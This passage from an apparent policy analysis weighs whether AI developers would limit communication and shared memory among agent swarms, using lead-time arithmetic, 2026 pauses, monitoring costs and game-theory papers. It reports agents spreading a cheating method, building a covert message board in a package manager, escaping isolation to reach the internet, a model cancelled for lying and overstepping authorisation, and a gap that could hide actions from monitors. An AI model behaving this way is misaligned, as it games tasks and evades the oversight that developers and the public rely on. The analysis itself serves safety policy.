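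But there was no comparison group without channels. The agent that found the flaw did so in its own work, so isolation wouldn't have stopped it. The behaviour also recurred in separate runs, which fits Anderson's warning that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies. Most of the other agents that cheated, however, seem to have learned the method from the library. Without the library, they would have had to find the flaw themselves, and probably fewer than 14 agents would have cheated, though one determined agent might still have claimed many of the problems.

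The audit also failed to stop anything, because nobody read the agents' reports in time. So the run gives a good reason to prefer recorded channels to hidden ones, but a weaker reason to prefer them to no channels at all, since that preference depends on whether someone acts on the record in time. Agents in *The Troy Moment*, who weren't competing to claim problems, were more careful with what they read and usually checked a colleague's claim against the source code before acting on it.

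A narrower library might have worked better than an open one or none. If the system had held each proof for an hour before publishing it, the method couldn't have spread through the library in 27 minutes, and agents could still have posted warnings on the board. But agents could have described the method in direct messages, and the delay would also have held back genuine proofs. Every agent had the library, so the run doesn't show how much the library contributed to the 37 correct solutions.

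Schroeder de Witt argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) that narrowing a channel does not necessarily reduce the worst possible harm proportionally, because agents that already share expectations may need only a few bits to coordinate.

### Usefulness against channel size

When the sender knows what the receiver needs, usefulness probably rises steeply at first as the channel widens, then levels off. If the sender has to guess, the rise is closer to a straight line. In very wide channels, usefulness can fall because irrelevant material distracts the receiver.

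| Size of channel | Usefulness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low if a necessary fact is out of reach, otherwise close to the maximum | Measured in small groups |
| One link, or a message of about 100 tokens | Most of the gain if the sender knows what matters, but sometimes a loss | Measured on exam questions and single steps |
| One question and a short reply | The full gain if the receiver knows what to ask | Measured on artificial lookups |
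| Longer messages or more links | Little further gain in most tests | Measured at a few sizes, on short tasks |
| Everything the sender knows | Level or falling, depending on the receiver | Measured for one receiver at a time |
| Any size, with 1,000 agents working for weeks | Unknown | Not measured |

The ContextBench results come closest to showing how accuracy on one task changes across the full range of message sizes, but they cover only three sizes. With GPT-5.4, accuracy rises from 60.0% with no message to 85.3% with a short one, then falls to 77.7% with the whole context. Shared memory can follow the same pattern, since agents did worse when it kept every step than when a controller chose what to keep.

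A single curve also leaves out differences between the parts of a job. On the browser, a dozen tokens are enough to report a renamed function. Explaining a design decision might take 500, and the colleague who needs the explanation may not know to ask for it. The company could find where its own curve bends by capping handoffs at 20, 100 and 500 tokens on similar parts of the browser, giving each part the same total token budget, and counting the features that work at the end.

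## Would developers accept the cost?

Suppose the browser company tried several caps on handoffs and found that with a cap of 100 tokens its agents still finished 95% as many features. It would then have to decide whether the extra safety was worth 5% of its output. The argument that a developer would refuse has four premises:

1. Buyers would notice the lost output.
2. Rivals would not bear the same loss.
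3. The loss would exceed the harm that the developer expects to suffer itself if it does nothing.
4. No rule or agreement would bind everyone.

If all four claims are true, a developer that limits its agents loses business to companies that don't, and those companies' agents remain as dangerous. The argument doesn't cover limits that raise output, such as a ban on locked task files like the one that slowed Cursor's agents, because a developer would adopt those limits anyway.

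### What buyers would notice

Developers already sell teams of agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra" mode that works harder on a task and delegates parts of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic product in which a lead agent splits up a question, subagents search at the same time, and the lead agent combines their findings. Anthropic said such systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. Such a product sells only if buyers value the better answers enough to pay for the extra tokens. But buyers weren't paying for much communication between agents, because the subagents reported to the lead agent and could not coordinate with one another.

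Buyers can't see the messages between agents, but they can compare results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and said it had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark for multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A developer that adopted a limit could lose that kind of advantage, but the loss might be small if it also reorganised the work. On the office tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, a single agent scored only three points below the best group of communicating agents.

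Memory is an ordinary product feature too. By the end of 2025, both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude could carry information from one conversation to the next. Buyers would quickly notice if memory disappeared, since agents that forgot their users' coding rules scored close to zero in the tests by Hu and colleagues. They would be much less likely to notice if agents working for different customers stopped learning from each other, since shared lessons raised scores by about four points at most in those tests. Many businesses also would not want a competitor's agents to learn from theirs.

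Some buyers want limits on what agents can do. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises companies that buy agents to require technical controls and human oversight suited to how freely the agent acts, and it lists unauthorised communications among the risks. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A customer on those terms might well prefer a more restricted agent, especially if the agent has access to the customer's payment systems. Buyers would probably notice a large loss of output, but not all of them would choose the product with the most output.

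The largest groups of agents may be those that developers use internally rather than sell. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents on its internal platform in September 2026. If a developer's own agents get less done, customers notice only when its next model is late or disappointing. For this internal work, the main commercial risk is that a rival's research will move faster.

### How long a lead would last

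Suppose a developer is four months ahead, meaning that its nearest rival needs four months to reach the point where the developer is now. The developer then limits its agents and moves at a fraction r of the rival's speed. After t months, the rival has advanced by t and the developer by rt. The rival catches up when

t = 4 + rt

so t = 4 / (1 − r).

| Developer's speed relative to the rival's (r) | Months until the rival catches up |
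|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 2/7 | 5.6 |

The last row uses the research speeds of 20 and 70 from *AI 2027*, which are fictional.

The lead lasts more than three years with a 10% slowdown (r = 0.9), but only eight months with a 50% slowdown. A developer can also drop the limit if the rival gets too close, which makes a small loss easier to accept but gives everyone else less reason to rely on the limit. A developer with no lead can accept less of a slowdown, because even at r = 0.9 it would be 1.2 months behind after a year.

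The calculation assumes that both speeds stay constant, that the rival adopts no limit, and that neither company copies the other or makes a sudden breakthrough. Assuming constant speeds probably overstates how long the lead would last. If better models speed up research, a developer that falls behind does its research with worse models, so r keeps falling. Copying would also help the rival catch up sooner, but it could help the developer stay close afterwards.

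A loss of agent output is also not the same as a loss of research speed. In the tests by Fioresi and colleagues, removing shared memory made teams running GPT-5.1 take about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long. Take 1.5 as an example. If agents' work accounts for half the time a research project takes, and the other half goes on training runs and human decisions, the developer's relative speed is

r = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.8

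and its lead lasts 20 months. If agents' work takes up all the time, r falls to 0.67 and the lead lasts 12 months. The same limit therefore becomes more expensive as a company automates more of its research. Wei Dai's argument that coordination helps AIs compete is a reason to expect r to be below 1, but it doesn't supply a value.

The formula doesn't account for how rivals respond. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers in a race. If one slows down, the others may slow down or speed up, depending on how much they stand to gain from commercial leadership compared with what they would keep anyway. Under Gan's main assumptions, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one developer, and they partly match a large one. Premise 2 is therefore mostly true under these assumptions, but one developer's restraint doesn't make its rivals speed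 up.

### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers did accept some costs in 2026, mostly after their agents had done something alarming. In July, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could work on a problem for a very long time. The company's tests had missed behaviour that appeared only once staff used the model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the model had helped disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. Its persistence made it useful but also gave it more opportunities to do things its users had not asked for. OpenAI later restored limited access.

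The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to impose much broader restrictions, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when OpenAI published the announcement on August 18. OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engadget reports that an employee told a security conference that numerous teams had dropped everything to help. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training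 for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The pause ended on October 1 after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

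OpenAI also cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says observers expected a major improvement in work without human help. OpenAI held the model back because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

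Anthropic made similar sacrifices over the summer. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers.

These sacrifices were real but temporary. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead, and OpenAI would have lost that much time only if all research had stopped. A permanent 10% slowdown would cause the same 25-day delay in a little over eight months, and the delay would keep growing. A company's willingness to pause for two weeks is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a permanent limit.

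None of these measures appears to have placed a lasting limit on communication or memory among the agents that customers use. The lasting changes were in OpenAI's research environment, where the company requires stronger isolation for programs that models write and has removed some services that several workloads shared. The agents behind the July attack had set up their message board inside a shared service, a package manager. Training resumed with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These rules close channels between agents, but mainly channels that nobody intended.

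#### The price of reading everything

OpenAI's new monitoring system is the best evidence that a developer will accept a continuing cost without waiting for an agreement. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

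OpenAI estimates that this takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute it monitors. If the total is fixed, the monitored agents have

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83%

of the compute they would otherwise have had, a loss of about 17%. That's as large as the highest loss Ouyang and colleagues measured when agents started each task without notes from earlier ones. The effect on OpenAI's research as a whole must be smaller, because the company doesn't monitor all its computing in this way.

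OpenAI has accepted a loss of this size on some of its work, but it did so after a public disaster and chose monitoring over closing permitted channels. Monitoring gives it a chance to intervene. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the work. The cheating in DeepMind's experiment was over in 27 minutes, so an alert at OpenAI's target speed might have come too late to stop it.

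#### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for increasingly capable models. The rewrite removed a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

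That condition is close to the lead-time calculation, since a company with a large lead can slow down without losing it. The change supports the view that developers won't promise restraint that binds them whatever their rivals do. Anthropic still paused some work six months after removing the pledge, but outsiders can't rely on the company to pause when it hasn't promised to.

The pauses also weaken premise 2. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some work in the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by acting alone. This may happen again, since companies that train similar agents are likely to have similar problems. But it depends on accidents happening at about the same time, and developers with less public trouble may have lost nothing.

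### Whose harm the developer counts

Premise 3 is that a developer loses more from a limit than it expects to lose without one. Much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people, so a limit could be well worth the cost for society but not for the developer.

Gan calculates how large this difference might be when the harm is a catastrophe that would end every lab's business. Each lab can reduce the danger by slowing down, because safety research then has more time to progress. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard (roughly, the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race) before slowing down became worthwhile:

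all labs under a common rule: d

each lab acting alone: Nd + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, and d is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses if it comes a month later. π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning that prize.

The first term is N times as large for a lab acting alone, because the lab counts only one Nth of the danger it adds but receives the full benefit of its own speed. The second term reflects what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. This term disappears under a common rule because no lab gets ahead.

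With three labs, d = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two values are

under a common rule: 0.25%

acting alone: 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

Gan's paper is about speed, but the same comparison applies to a limit on communication. Suppose a limit delays a lab's progress by a month and would reduce total hazard by 2% if every lab adopted it. The three labs would accept it under a common rule, because 2% is more than 0.25%. A lab deciding alone would refuse it, because 2% is less than 8.3%, even though all three would be better off if they all accepted.

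The 8.3% figure rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that makes them do so in the model. This is why the second term is so large. Without the prize, the figure would be 0.75%. With Gan's value of κ, a lab four months ahead of two equal rivals would still have only about a 40% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

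The model also leaves out smaller harms, many of which may fall on the developer itself. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led OpenAI to pause some of its most valuable training for two weeks, about 4% of a year. If the company expected one such interruption a year, it should be willing to give up roughly 4% of that work to prevent it, even if it cared nothing about Hugging Face. The true figure might be higher, since other research stopped too and engineers had to rebuild the security systems. But a limit on messages would have been worth this much only if it had worked, and isolation had already failed with these agents. The September pause began with one model reaching the internet, which a limit on messages between agents would not have prevented.

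Liability could make developers pay for more of the harm. US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it could make both the companies that build agents and the businesses that use them civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. It was still a bill in November. If it passed, developers might accept limits that they would now reject. The provider's terms that hold customers responsible have the opposite effect, because the developer keeps the extra revenue from a less restricted agent while its customers bear more of the risk.

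Premise 3 therefore seems most plausible for the worst outcomes, where a developer would share the loss with everyone else, and least plausible for embarrassing accidents that shut down the developer's own research.

### Agreements to slow down

People at the companies say they would prefer to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to pace their progress so safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk then expressed support.

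Katja Grace doubts that agreement is as difficult as people assume. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that these four men are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting difficult things done, and asks what would stop them if they decided on a mutual pause. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats premise 4 as obvious. But she doesn't describe how they would verify such a deal, and the companies' leaders need the cooperation of governments that may not want a pause. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

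The companies have begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The collaboration could help them share methods for monitoring agents, but it doesn't commit any of them to a limit.

#### When restraint can hold without a law

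A deal between companies doesn't always need a law to enforce it, because each company may prefer to hold back as long as the others do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this happens in two papers.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. If the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each company continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each prefers to stop provided that the other stops too. The difficulty then is that a company that stops first has to hope its rival will notice and follow.

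Here trust means the probability that a company assigns to its rival being rational, as opposed to being the kind of company that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better information about a rival makes stopping first less risky, because the rival learns of it sooner. But it also means a company loses less by waiting for the rival to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, this can break an agreement that would otherwise have held, unless detection is very fast.

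In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from this paper that slowing AI development would require companies to share information about their progress, along with tools for checking what they share. He compares this with nuclear arms control.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, and the danger depends on how far the leading company's capabilities exceed it. When the danger is low, the companies always race. When it is high, they slow to the pace of safety research without a government requiring it, and at intermediate levels either result is possible. If a company can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

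Both papers include only two companies, and neither covers communication among agents. But they suggest that a voluntary limit is more likely to last if developers can check what their rivals are doing and believe that coordination among agents is very dangerous.

A limit on internal agents would be particularly hard to check. Competitors can see when a company releases a model, but not whether 30,000 agents inside the company are using a common store. Outside evaluators could check this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed part of OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problems that affected its safeguards in use, though the two organisations had not verified this.

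Agents might also break an agreement without their developer knowing. When OpenAI tested its improved defences with teams of agents, the agents "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries", according to the statement ANI quotes. A developer could therefore honestly report that its agents were isolated and be wrong. An agreement would need to distinguish a developer that opened a forbidden channel from one whose agents found a gap. Otherwise, companies might have a reason not to look for gaps.

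#### What the existing rules cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from moving fast as it did before.

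The accord could be more useful for limiting communication than for slowing development, because a rule about which systems agents can access is a safety control. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways. That process might cover a package manager that agents had turned into a message board, but it doesn't obviously cover a forum that the company provided.

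A declaration announced in Paris in November has a similar weakness. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported independent assessments, better incident reporting and ways to interrupt a model, but the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or system of penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

No law or technical standard seems to limit how much AI agents may communicate with each other. Mayer Brown explains that the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law on automated decisions base a company's duties on a system's risk and on whether the company develops or uses it. A developer may have to test an agent, document it and keep logs, while the company using it may have to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Logging requirements could help overseers read agents' messages, but they don't limit how many the agents send.

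Data protection law comes closer to limiting memory, because it restricts how long organisations can keep personal information. It would affect an agent's notes about a customer but not its notes about a browser's font code. The UK's data protection regulator has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly used unauthorised communication channels. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these are enquiries and that the regulator has found nobody in breach. The regulator has asked for evidence for its guidance and a statutory code, which could eventually cover such channels.

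Wright (2026), in *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, reported in September that some experts wanted tighter rules as agents became better at working together. Premise 4 was still true at the end of 2026, at least for communication and memory, but governments and companies could change that.

Even a rule that applied to everyone might achieve less than expected. When Gan requires every lab in the model to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs also raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but the extra research cancels part of the benefit. Developers could similarly respond to a limit on communication by running more agents to make up for the lost output. They would then have more agents to monitor and more that might find a hidden channel.

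### Limits a developer could adopt alone

Together, the four premises are most convincing when a limit causes a large, lasting loss on work that rivals also do. Many limits on communication and memory don't cause such a loss. The table gives a judgment on each kind of limit, based on measured losses where available and on what developers accepted in 2026.

| Limit | Likely loss for the developer | Would it need an agreement? |
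|---|---|---|
| Remove shared stores that nobody meant agents to use | Engineering work and some delay | No. OpenAI has begun doing this |
| Keep separate memories for different customers | Small, and some customers would prefer it | No |
| Limit what enters a shared memory and remove old notes | None, or a gain, in several tests | No |
| Record and monitor messages | Roughly 20% extra compute where OpenAI does it | Not for OpenAI, at least after an incident |
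| Cap messages or restrict who can send them | Small for well-divided work, but larger when agents don't know what others need | Probably not, if the developer can make exceptions |
| Allow agents to exchange only text | Little accuracy but much more time in small tests, and unknown for frontier models | Probably, once latent communication works well |
| Wipe all saved state after each task | 6–17% of completed tasks in one set of tests, and perhaps much more on long jobs | Probably, for long jobs |
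| Remove messages and shared memory from a research workforce | Unknown, and possibly very large | Almost certainly |

A developer could adopt most of the first five limits for its own benefit, because they prevent accidents it would have to pay for and sometimes improve the agents' work. These limits would still let a large workforce of agents coordinate through permitted channels, so they protect best against the dangers that developers already have a reason to avoid.

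The last three are harder because their cost may grow as agents improve and do more of a company's research. A developer with a comfortable lead might adopt one for a while, but would face pressure to drop it when a rival came close. The rule that agents exchange only text may be the easiest of the three to agree on, if developers do so before they depend on latent communication. A complete ban on messages between research agents would require every leading developer to give up something it already uses, and to trust that thousands of agents inside other companies weren't exchanging messages either.
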